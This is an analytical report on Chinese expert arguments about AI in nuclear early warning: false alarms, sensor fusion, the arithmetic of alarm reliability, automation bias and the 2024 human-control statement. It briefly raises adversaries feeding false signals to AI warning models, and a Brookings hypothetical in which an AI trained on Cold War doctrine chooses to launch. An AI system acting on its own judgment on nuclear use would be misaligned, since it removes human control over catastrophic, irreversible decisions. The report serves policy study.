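# Chinese expert arguments on false alarms, spoofing and short decision time in AI-assisted nuclear warning

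## How nuclear warning works, and which Chinese experts write about AI in it

Nuclear early warning means detecting and assessing a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and Russia have long run early warning systems, and China is building one. Planners now ask how much of the work artificial intelligence (AI) could take over. Since about 2018, a number of Chinese scholars and military officers have warned that using AI this way could lead to a war nobody intended. An AI system could report an attack that is not happening, or its operators could trust it too much. An adversary could feed false signals to the sensors. Leaders could have too few minutes to check a warning, and one country could mistake another's technical failure for the start of an attack.

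Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders about nuclear weapons. The American system comprises more than 200 separate programs, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, held with 30 officials and specialists. Americans in the field sum up the purpose of NC3 as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be usable on a proper order and never without one. This formula doesn't cover the case that worries the Chinese writers, in which an authorized leader gives a valid order because the warning was wrong.

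### From launch to order

China has published little about how a warning moves through its own system, so this section uses the American system as its example. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in 2011. The Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Some equipment and procedures may have changed since 2011, but Hayes judges that the basic design is still the same.

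When a missile leaves its silo, infrared satellites pick up the heat of its exhaust, and software and operators on the ground have to distinguish that heat from aurora, solar glare, interference and satellites already in orbit. Strategic Command calls this step detection. Operators can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but according to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Lowering the sensitivity reduces false alarms (warnings of attacks that are not happening) but increases the risk of missing a real attack.

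People choose the setting, and the Americans choose different ones for different missiles. For short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false alarms. For an attack on North America, they insist on an unambiguous warning. The same satellites feed both systems, and Hayes points out that bad data or a cyber intrusion could therefore affect both at once.

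Detection is also the first stage where AI could be used. A model trained on past sensor readings could filter out glare and interference before a person looks at the screen.

Analysts next use the launch site and direction of flight to work out whether the missile threatens anyone they are supposed to protect. The instruction's term for this is discrimination. They set aside scheduled American and Canadian launches and try to identify the missile's type. An AI classifier could do this too, and a mistake would affect what happens further up the chain, where the label given to a missile prompts particular actions.

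Some minutes into its flight, the missile comes into view of ground-based radars. The United States operates them in Alaska, California, Massachusetts and Greenland, among other places, and its warning network also uses one in England run by Britain's Royal Air Force. American practice relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensor types working on different physical principles must agree before anyone treats a warning as real. Glare can cause a false detection in an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo, so a single natural cause is unlikely to produce both signals. AI could fuse the two streams into one picture, but the rule protects against false alarms only as long as the two channels stay independent. If one model interprets both, a fault in that model can corrupt both.

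The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command, then validates and assesses the warning and alerts both governments. Information goes to the US president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. People remain involved at many points, often by voice over a telephone conference. In peacetime, operators who warn forces overseas must take two separate actions to release a missile report, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis the site commander may cut that to one, a small change that weakens a safeguard against false alarms.

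In the last stage, officers brief the president. Only the president or a legal successor can authorise nuclear use, choosing among options that planners have mostly prepared in advance. The order then goes to the crews. One of the reviewers Hayes consulted put the timescale for this kind of warning at "minutes and tens of minutes". AI could be used at this stage to summarise the evidence, predict what the adversary will do next, or propose responses.

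Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to fuse data for early warning. They also heard that it is probably exploring machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote. It was unclear whether the United States is considering generative models, the kind behind chatbots. Participants placed early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, at least with rule-based software, and planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones.

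That last judgment is hard to reconcile with the workshop's own test for risk. Participants said that AI output is safer where people can check it without time pressure and more dangerous where it supports a rapid decision that nobody can validate. A missile warning almost certainly belongs in the second group. Chinese writers pay a great deal of attention to the warning stage.

### Launch on warning and the pledge not to go first

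A leader's response to a warning depends on what the country could lose by waiting. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. If enough of its missiles would survive, its leaders can treat a warning with suspicion and wait to see whether anything explodes. If they expect the first wave to destroy most of the missiles, they are under pressure to fire before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch on warning.

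American strategists argued about launch on warning for decades. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) recounts that the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the Washington Post. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, was its most persistent critic. Supporters argue that an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack, but critics respond that the policy allows an error in the warning system to start a nuclear war, with very little to prevent it.

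Both Chinese and Western writers say they want to protect strategic stability. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, defines this narrowly as a state in which countries are confident that no adversary can undermine their nuclear deterrent. A wider definition, common in the field, is that neither side gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by building more weapons (arms race stability). Under the narrow definition, AI can damage stability before anyone deploys it, because a government only has to become less confident in its deterrent.

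China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) notes that the country's arms control white paper of November 2025 repeats the pledge. A country that retaliates only after warheads have exploded on its soil needs no warning system to keep such a pledge, but one that retaliates on warning can keep it only as long as its warnings are right. If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first, even if its leaders sincerely believed they were retaliating. The closer China moves to launching on warning, the more its pledge depends on sensors and software.

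The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", which means retaliating after a warning but before impact. It adds that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, reads this as dual phenomenology, the use of two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, as in the American and Russian systems.

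These are one government's assessments of a rival. Many are qualified with "probably", and outsiders can check only some of them. For example, the Pentagon also says that China has likely loaded more than 100 of its new missile silos. Korda and his colleagues, who monitor the silo fields on commercial satellite images, have not found enough evidence to corroborate that, though Korda acknowledges that the Pentagon may have other intelligence.

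China's motive for building early warning is easier to document than its hardware. Its arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620 today. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, attributes this growth mainly to Chinese leaders' doubts that their small force could survive an American strike and then get through American missile defenses. The same fears make early warning attractive, and they explain why Chinese experts discuss AI in warning together with the use of AI to find mobile missile launchers.

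The public knows almost nothing about AI inside the Chinese system. Alex Lewis Richter, who surveyed the Chinese literature in 2025 for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, says Beijing is opaque about its nuclear operations in general, let alone its specific plans for AI. He acknowledges that analysis of the experts' writing therefore has limited predictive power. Foreign analysts still read the experts closely because there is little else to read.

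### The writers and their employers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, employs the experts who are closest to the weapons. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, have published in Chinese technical journals on how AI-enabled cyberattacks could add to the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the armed forces, runs commentaries on the same themes. One from July 2021 warned that swarms of drones could attack China's nuclear forces and that an adversary could mislead an AI model by choosing what information to expose or hide. These writers may well know more about Chinese systems than anyone else who publishes, though they presumably also have the least freedom to write about what they know.

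The China Institute of International Studies is the Foreign Ministry's research institute, so its staff are closer to diplomacy than to military operations. In April 2025, Zhang Gaosheng, who works there, described in the news outlet The Paper several ways that AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), founded in 2018, has the most sustained contact with Americans. Since October 2019 it has held a Track II dialogue on AI (regular talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments) with the Brookings Institution in Washington. The two had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, when CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, an English collection by members of its AI project (Xiao,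 Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao Qian is the center's deputy director and Sun Chenghao is a fellow there. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, teaches at Peking University. Peking University and Fudan University in Shanghai are the other main academic homes for this work. All three universities belong to the state, so their experts are independent of the government only to a degree.

These experts write for different readers, and their texts differ in strength as evidence. An article in a Chinese journal usually gives the fullest version of an argument, addressed to other Chinese specialists. It is decent evidence of what reasoning those specialists find respectable, but weaker evidence that the reasoning originated with them. For example, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses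 for AI follows a 2019 article by James Johnson in the English-language Journal of Cyber Policy. A Chinese article and a Western one that name the same danger may therefore contain the same argument, not two independent ones.

A newspaper commentary is short, and its readers include soldiers. It shows which worries the army's editors are willing to present to them. The 2021 piece focuses much more on what an adversary could do to China than on what China's own software might get wrong.

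Essays in English for foreign readers are at least partly advocacy. Xiao wrote before President Trump's 2026 visit to China and asked Washington for "a shift in mindset", away from treating China only as a rival in AI. The essay's warnings may still be right, but a concession in such a text is more informative than a warning because the author had less reason to include it.

None of these texts is official policy, not even those from the Foreign Ministry's institute and the army's newspaper. A scholar who warns against AI in early warning may not know what the Rocket Force, the PLA branch that operates the land-based missiles, is buying.

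Two collections make this material available to readers without Chinese. The volume that Saalman edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) was the first in English. It has 13 contributors from East Asia, Russia and the United States, and grew out of a workshop that SIPRI held in Beijing in September 2018 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body. Saalman reports that machine learning has "a strong allure" for countries with weaker early-warning systems, and that East Asian experts stressed the advantage of machines that apply objective criteria, avoid human error and react faster. A country that doubts its people can respond in time to a disarming strike therefore has reason to want machine learning in its warning system.

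Saalman also describes "strategic time pressure", the volume's term for the pressure military leaders feel to delegate more command to machines as AI speeds up battlefield decisions. A country that suspects it is falling behind feels this pressure most. The same fear of a first strike can therefore lead an expert both to recommend AI in the warning system and to worry about its effects.

Su and Yuan compiled the second collection, an annotated bibliography, for the European Leadership Network, a group of former and serving European leaders that also commissioned volumes on French, Russian and British thinking. They translated passages by Chinese authors, some of whom expect AI to identify a nuclear attack faster and more accurately. Others write about errors that nobody can predict or explain, data that an adversary has tampered with, and too little time to make decisions. Su and Yuan found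 the literature divided on whether AI would stabilise or destabilise relations between nuclear powers. The bibliography is a good guide to the range of Chinese opinion, but it is weak evidence of how many people hold each view, because two compilers chose the excerpts and most are only a paragraph long.

They did find that policy experts, academics and some PLA officers writing unofficially generally agreed on one point, that at the strategic level AI should remain an assistant and people should make the final decision, even if the technology improves quickly. Official statements were vaguer at the time. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" without explicitly mentioning nuclear ones.

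### What Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024

Biden and Xi closed part of that gap in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) that they affirmed the need for humans "instead of AI" to control the decision. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

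The wording covers only one step in the chain, the decision. It does not mention the satellites, the filtering of their data, the classification of a launch, the combining of infrared and radar data, or the options that officers put before a leader. A president who personally ordered a launch after software had filtered the signals, identified the missile and drafted the options would therefore comply fully. Neither government's account defines human control or provides a way to check that the other side maintains it. According to the Federation of American Scientists workshop, four of the five major nuclear powers had made similar political statements, with no agreed understanding of what they mean in practice.

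Chinese experts sometimes describe the understanding as broader than it is. Sun calls it a clear red line and a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which would cover much more than the decision to use them. But the same essay concedes that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is "unrealistic" and says that both countries should also consider its benefits. Sun proposes breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into their separate steps, identifying the risk at each, and looking for red lines that both sides could accept. That would be slow even between governments that trusted each other, and Sun expects little openness about nuclear systems in the near term. The two countries did, however, agree in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI.

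## False alarms: why warning systems err and what AI changes

Operators can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks (false negatives), or the reverse, but they cannot eliminate both, because sensor readings are ambiguous. An infrared satellite measures brightness, and sunlit cloud can be as bright as a rocket's exhaust. Software uses the reading to score how closely the object resembles a missile, and someone has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. Most missiles score high and most clouds score low, but the ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

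Moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed launches, or the reverse. Reducing both takes better information, which can come from a sharper sensor, a different kind of sensor, or software, including AI, that gets more out of the same readings. A model that has learned how an exhaust plume brightens and moves over several seconds could tell it from a cloud that looks identical in a single frame. But a test showing only that a new model catches more launches proves very little, since a lower threshold would do that too, so the buyer needs to know both error rates.

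The right threshold depends on how bad each error would be, and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a rule for it. Let p be the probability, before any alarm, that an attack is under way. Let F be the harm of retaliating against an attack that never happened, and M the harm of failing to respond in time to a real one. A leader should act on the evidence only if an attack would be likelier to produce it than ordinary conditions would, by a factor greater than

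(1 − p)/p × F/M

If the chance of an attack at a given moment is one in a million, and a missed attack and a mistaken retaliation are equally harmful, retaliating requires evidence that is about a million times more likely under an attack than without one. If a missed attack is ten times worse than a mistaken retaliation, a factor of 100,000 is enough. The harm from a missed attack, M, is small for a country with a secure second-strike capability. A country that expects to lose its missiles has a large M and will accept weaker evidence.

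### Which mistake Chinese analysts fear more

In "Fear of false negatives" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2018), Saalman drew on 904 technical writings in Chinese about AI to argue that Chinese analysts fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. Richter and Tom's "Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture" (*China Brief*, 2026) summarises her finding that the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly looking for ways to avoid false negatives, or missed attacks.

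In Gady's 2018 interview, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman used "false negative" more broadly than engineers do. She meant failing to "anticipate and respond quickly enough" to an attack, and she included the fear of being caught off guard by a rival's new technology. Her example was the hypersonic glider, which the United States and Russia pursued and China rapidly developed and tested. A Chinese text urging the country to match a new American weapon would fit this definition, but readers could not infer from it where operators should set a satellite's threshold.

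Saalman also told Gady that Chinese military planners recognise the danger of a false positive, which she linked to false information entering their systems. The thesis is therefore about which error planners emphasise. This still matters because a planner who worries mainly about missed attacks will lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

The number of papers on a problem roughly reflects what engineers find interesting or can get funded, but it is a poor guide to how a military operates its satellites. The thesis may also be out of date. Richter and Tom cite studies from 2019 and 2020 in which researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy examined what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. China had fewer than half as many warheads in 2018 as it has now, and a larger force should make a missed warning less dangerous. But the doubts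 about survival that Zhang documents would make analysts fear a missed attack, and the buildup suggests that Chinese leaders still have those doubts.

### Three Cold War false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. AI would probably not have helped. The exercise's designers had built the data to look like an attack, so a classifier reading it would probably have reported one.

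On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed missiles coming from submarines, and the count kept changing. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a failing chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to the chip. Even without AI, an ordinary error-checking code on each message would have exposed the corruption.

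*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 post on the blog russianforces.org, argues that nobody can be certain an AI system's assessment is correct, because nobody normally knows how the system reached it. Engineers in 1980 could find and replace the part that caused the false alarms, but a neural network that mistakes a cloud for a missile may have no broken part.

The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today, 2016). Satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, and his job was to alert his superiors (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). Petrov told them it was a false alarm, later explaining that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.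 The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

This is the only one of the three alarms that a better filter might have prevented, and only if the filter had been trained on data from that particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. The Soviet satellites were new, so such data may not have existed. Petrov doubted the alarm because of his belief about how Americans would fight, not because of infrared readings, and a model's training data would not have included that belief if it came only from sensors.

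Richter and Tom report that a PLA Daily commentary of 20 July 2021 used the 1980 and 1983 cases to caution against automated nuclear retaliation. The cases support that caution well, because in both, warning systems indicated an attack and people with other information or common sense did not believe it. A system that launched on the warning alone would have started a war.

The commentary argues only against automated retaliation, which Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to adopt. It leaves open whether AI should filter the data that people see. The cases are also weaker evidence for human judgment than they look. Even if people caught three out of three serious alarms, that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 60 per cent. Other officers were on duty on other nights, and they might have judged the alarm differently than Petrov did.

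### How much one alarm proves

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a country's satellites produce a serious false alarm once in ten years, or 0.1 a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the satellites would detect 99 per cent of attacks. True alarms then arrive at a rate of 0.0001 × 0.99, or 0.000099 a year. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

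0.000099 / (0.1 + 0.000099) ≈ 0.1 per cent

About 999 in every 1,000 alarms would be false, even though the satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks, because attacks are so much rarer than glitches. A 99 per cent detection rate therefore doesn't mean that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real.

Adding a radar that wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms cuts confirmed false alarms to 0.0001 a year. That is about the rate of real attacks, so a confirmed alarm is real about half the time, assuming for simplicity that the radar detects every attack the satellites detect. Dual phenomenology is valuable because it makes a confirmed alarm about 500 times as likely to be real as an alarm from the satellites alone, without improving either sensor.

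Most of that benefit disappears if the same software interprets data from both sensors and makes the same mistakes about each. If the second sensor then wrongly confirms 1 in 10 false alarms, only about 1 per cent of confirmed alarms are real, though the screen still shows that two sensors agree.

To judge AI by the same arithmetic, suppose an AI filter removes nine in ten of the satellites' false alarms and no real alarms.

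| Arrangement | False alarms that pass every check, per year | Chance that such an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Satellites with AI filter | 0.01 | 1% |
| Satellites and independent radar | 0.0001 | 50% |
| Satellites and radar with shared software | 0.01 | 1% |
| AI filter, with shared software for both | 0.001 | 9% |
| AI filter on satellites, independent radar | 0.00001 | 91% |

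Combining an AI filter on the satellites with an independent radar gives by far the best result. If a single AI model reads both sensors instead, operators would see fewer satellite alarms and probably conclude that the system had improved, even though confirmed alarms would be ten times as frequent as with the old satellites and a separate radar. The case for AI in warning therefore depends at least as much on where engineers put it as on its accuracy.

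If the satellite and the radar each catch 99 per cent of attacks, requiring both to agree lowers detection to about 98 per cent, which matters to a government that fears missing an attack. In a crisis that raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100 for the year, a satellite alarm alone is about 9 per cent likely to be real, and one that an independent radar confirms is 99 per cent likely to be real. Leaders are right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, but this also makes a glitch most dangerous then.

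### What Chinese writers expect from AI

Chinese experts cited in Richter's 2025 survey for the Jamestown Foundation say commanders cannot act quickly because they have too much information about what an adversary is doing. They are optimistic that AI could screen the incoming data, improve their quality, and separate real warnings from false ones. The survey attributes this argument to a 2021 article in the Journal of Intelligence, a Chinese academic journal. Writing in National Defence Technology in 2022, Han Hongtao expected similar benefits from machine learning that cross-checks intelligence from several sources, and thought it might identify a nuclear attack "more quickly and reliably".

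Western optimists make nearly the same claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection, if governments implement it properly. They wanted to combine the precision and speed of machines with the flexible judgment of people, and they warned about operators who trust the machine too much. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), written for the British institute Chatham House, Messmer also thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand the risks better.

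These arguments depend heavily on the condition "properly implemented." As the table shows, the same filter can make a confirmed warning far more trustworthy or less so, depending on how engineers connect it. Whether the sensors stay separate is the most important part of the design, and some optimists don't specify it.

Some Chinese experts who are optimistic about AI in nuclear warning also warn of its dangers. In the June 2021 issue of the Journal of Intelligence, Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing wrote that with intelligent early warning it is "difficult to effectively intervene and prevent false alarms", and that the risk of misjudgment will greatly increase. The passage, translated by Su and Yuan, is probably from the same article that the Jamestown survey cites as optimistic. The three also call AI the only way for major nuclear powers to innovate in nuclear intelligence. Wu Xiaolong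 and two colleagues wrote in a 2020 article that AI could identify nuclear attacks faster and more accurately, but that its unpredictability would make accidents and mistakes more likely. Dividing these experts into optimists and sceptics exaggerates their disagreement, because several of them seem to think that AI in warning is dangerous and that China will have to use it anyway.

Their reasons for expecting errors vary. Chen, Ge and Song worry that once software has classified an event, people will have trouble stopping a false alarm. Xu Jing and two colleagues wrote in 2021 that AI may be worse than people at telling a threat from "system anomalies", which fairly describes what went wrong in 1980. Wu and his colleagues stress that an AI system may be unable to explain its output, and conclude that people would be unlikely to believe an instruction that comes without reasons. If so, an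 unexplained false alarm would do less harm, but people would also be unlikely to act on an unexplained warning of a real attack.

Zhang Gaosheng made the pessimistic case for general readers in The Paper on 11 April 2025. According to the Jamestown survey, as AI becomes more deeply embedded in nuclear infrastructure, miscalculation becomes more likely, systems become more vulnerable, and the risk of unintended escalation grows. False alarms would come under miscalculation, but that summary doesn't make clear whether AI would produce more of them or leaders would handle them worse. Better testing could reduce the number of false alarms, but only better procedures could help leaders respond to them.

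### Too little data to learn from

The most specific objection in the Chinese literature is that there is too little data on nuclear warning to train a model well. The Jamestown survey cites an observer who expects poor training data to make models unreliable, particularly in the nuclear field, where relevant examples are few and hard to access. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting, in an article that Su and Yuan excerpt, list early warning among the nuclear tasks where data are still limited and AI has difficulty analysing them. They conclude that because AI cannot yet do these tasks well, it won't upset nuclear deterrence in the short term.

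Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin described the problem in more detail in 2022, for military command systems generally. Data are scarce, and few have labels that record the correct judgment. The usual kind of machine learning needs these labels because training compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the model accordingly. This comparison is impossible if no one recorded the right answer or the event has never happened.

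How much this matters depends on the task. A model can learn to recognise a rocket launch from real examples, because the world now carries out more than two hundred space launches a year, as well as missile tests, and a satellite watching them records their plumes along with plenty of cloud and glare. But there are no real examples to teach it that a group of launches is a nuclear attack, since no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says there are no training data for fighting nuclear wars, and gives this as one reason people will not hand nuclear decisions to machines. Most Chinese sceptics draw less hopeful conclusions from the same lack of data.

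Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop made a similar distinction. They listed a lack of "ground truth", meaning data whose correct interpretation is known, among the things that make a use of AI dangerous. By that standard, spotting a plume is a reasonable use of AI but interpreting an attack is a poor one, though both are part of early warning.

Zhao, Ye and Wang propose to fill the gap with online war games, which would draw on civilian resources and generate large samples for training. The data would be labelled, because the designer of a game knows which attacks in it are real. But the model would learn the designer's idea of an attack. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, which came out of the joint project with Tsinghua's CISS, illustrates this worry with Cold War cases, including September 1983. An AI trained on the doctrines and imagined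 scenarios of the period might have chosen to launch if leaders had trusted it with the decision. Nobody can test this counterfactual, and different scenarios might have produced a system less likely to launch.

Scarce data also make a finished system hard to check. If a warning system runs for T years without a serious false alarm, standard statistics allow its owners to say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/T a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred years would therefore take about 300 years without a serious false alarm. Engineers can speed this up by replaying old sensor recordings, which may contain thousands of clouds that could be mistaken for launches, but recordings only cover conditions that have already occurred. The same limit applies to older warning software, but engineers can also check its human-written rules for mistakes.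 With a neural network, they have to rely much more on the tests.

According to a separate article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on security, AI is in principle well suited to analysing sensor data, but today's models can confidently generate false information. That criticism applies more to generative models than to an infrared classifier, which only has to produce a score. It would apply fully to the other job that some Chinese scholars foresee for AI, which is offering commanders options for responding to a threat.

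In early 2025, the United States had no agreed guidance or metrics for deciding whether a given model is good enough, according to the Federation's workshop. The workshop's report recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with simpler changes that might achieve the same result at lower risk, and the 1980 chip failure is a good example of why. Revisiting their argument two years on, Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The slower adoption in nuclear operations gives the United States time to write the missing standards.

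### Does China require two sensors to agree?

If AI can either strengthen the independence of two sensors or remove it without anyone noticing, it matters a great deal whether China requires that independence. Richter and Tom conclude that it probably doesn't. They accept that China has infrared satellites and large radars that could confirm each other's reports. This is compatible with Korda's reading of the Pentagon report, which concerns the same equipment. But they doubt that China has a rule forbidding its leaders to act until both kinds of sensor have separately reported an attack.

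Part of their evidence is that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as requirements for the nuclear force but says very little about false alarms. In November 2025 the same university published praise for an official at a Rocket Force research academy who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. It is unclear which measures these were, and they may have had nothing to do with confirming a warning. Still, an organisation that publicly praises an official for removing such measures probably sees delay as the greater danger, as one would expect if Saalman's thesis is right.

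In technical journals, Chinese researchers propose engineering solutions to reduce false alarms. One group combines several radar scans before declaring a detection, and others study how to suppress false signals in infrared satellites. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang have worked on fusing data from many sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other PLA-affiliated researchers use AI-assisted models to combine readings from several sensors into one assessment. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, and infer that the PLA prefers technical solutions because these don't slow it down.

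Their worry about fusion is sound. Combining satellite and radar data can give a better result than either sensor alone, since noise in one matters less and the system keeps working if one fails. But an officer who sees "missile, 98 per cent" can no longer tell whether both sensors detected something or a strong signal from one outweighed a weak signal from the other, and with only minutes to decide, may well accept the number.

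The journals are weak evidence about Chinese procedure, though, because they cover engineering, and the rules for confirming a nuclear attack are among the most secret documents a government has. Outsiders learned what is in the American instruction of 2011 only through a freedom of information request, and China offers no equivalent. Research on fusion also does not show whether a country has the two-sensor rule. The United States already fuses warning data with older AI and keeps the rule, and Richter and Tom concede that fusion need not exclude it.

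Some of the optimism they cite comes from Richter's earlier survey, which also found sceptics. In the summary they write that China "likely lacks" the safeguard, but in the conclusion they write that high confidence is difficult and that China does not seem to be pursuing a robust version as a strategic priority. The evidence supports the milder wording in the conclusion. A reader could reasonably think it somewhat more likely than not that China has no strict rule, but should be ready to abandon that view if a single good document contradicts it.

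The rule would cover only part of the threat. Ballistic missiles have bright exhausts and follow predictable paths, but cruise missiles and bombers give off weak infrared signals and can change course, so they are much harder to confirm with two kinds of sensor. Many can also carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Chinese military writers discuss detecting them mainly as a step toward shooting them down, and Richter and Tom think China does not intend to launch nuclear weapons on warning of a cruise missile or bomber attack.

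They name several things that would change their minds. One is evidence that operators use fused data only as advice and then check the separate sensors. Another is a design in which one algorithm processes satellite data and a different one processes radar data, the arrangement that does best in the table above. Outsiders are unlikely to see either, but they might see more political discussion of false alarms. There has been a little already. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at CISS, argued in September 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Zhou was criticising President Biden's nuclear policy, but Richter and Tom read the remark as an indirect criticism of China's own move towards retaliating on warning.

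## Automation bias: whether a human in the chain is a real check

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people stopped a false alarm because they had other information or found the warning hard to believe. A government that promises to keep a human in the chain is relying on someone to do this again. An officer who confirms whatever appears on the screen satisfies the promise but adds no protection. The main reason to doubt that an officer would stop another false alarm is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

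Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University base a theory of nuclear escalation on automation bias. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, their 2025 article in the Chinese journal Global Review, is about how American military AI affects strategic stability with China.

### Ding and Jiang's argument

The American government said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop". Some Chinese experts take this to mean that a person must confirm any decision to launch or use a nuclear weapon. They don't dispute the assurance, but argue that the person's decision will inevitably depend on the AI's output.

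Time pressure is one reason a commander hands over part of the judgment to an AI system. In a nuclear crisis, the commander may have to decide very quickly, knowing that a mistake could be catastrophic. Stress impairs thinking just when there is the most information to absorb, so a system that can process all of it without stress is very attractive.

The other reason is habit. According to Ding and Jiang, people resent betrayal by another person more than failure by a machine, so they forgive machines more easily. When working with machines, they also wrongly assume that there is no alternative to the digital system and that the safety checks they relied on in an old system still exist in the new one. They accept the system's output uncritically, skip regular checks and underestimate hidden risks.

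That last mistake matters a great deal for nuclear warning. American officers have worked for decades with separate satellite and radar reports. If engineers replaced these with a single fused score, officers might still believe that two independent sensors supported every warning.

Depending on an AI system is more dangerous the more often it errs, and Ding and Jiang give four reasons to expect errors. Training data are scarce, so the system may misread a tense situation. Some facilities serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and the system may not account for the politics well enough to distinguish a conventional strike on such a site from an attack on the nuclear force. An adversary can feed it false signals. Finally, a model absorbs its developers' assumptions. Ding and Jiang say the system is much more likely to recommend an attack if American developers assume that China is hostile.

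They conclude that people may routinely hand part of command to AI while keeping formal authority, and that a crisis could then escalate out of control despite the human veto.

The argument about inherited hostility applies much more to some uses of AI than to others. A model that drafts options for a president could well reflect its developers' view of China. But an infrared classifier only scores how closely a bright spot resembles a rocket plume, which doesn't involve any view of China. Scarce data are also a bigger problem for interpreting an attack than for detecting a launch.

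Ding and Jiang also apply the argument unevenly. They recommend that China improve its warning and command systems with AI, and expect this to reduce misjudgments caused by wrong information or technical failure. But the psychology they describe applies to people in general, and they don't explain why Chinese officers would trust their machines less than American officers do. If the argument is sound, it also counts against their own recommendation.

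### The evidence they cite

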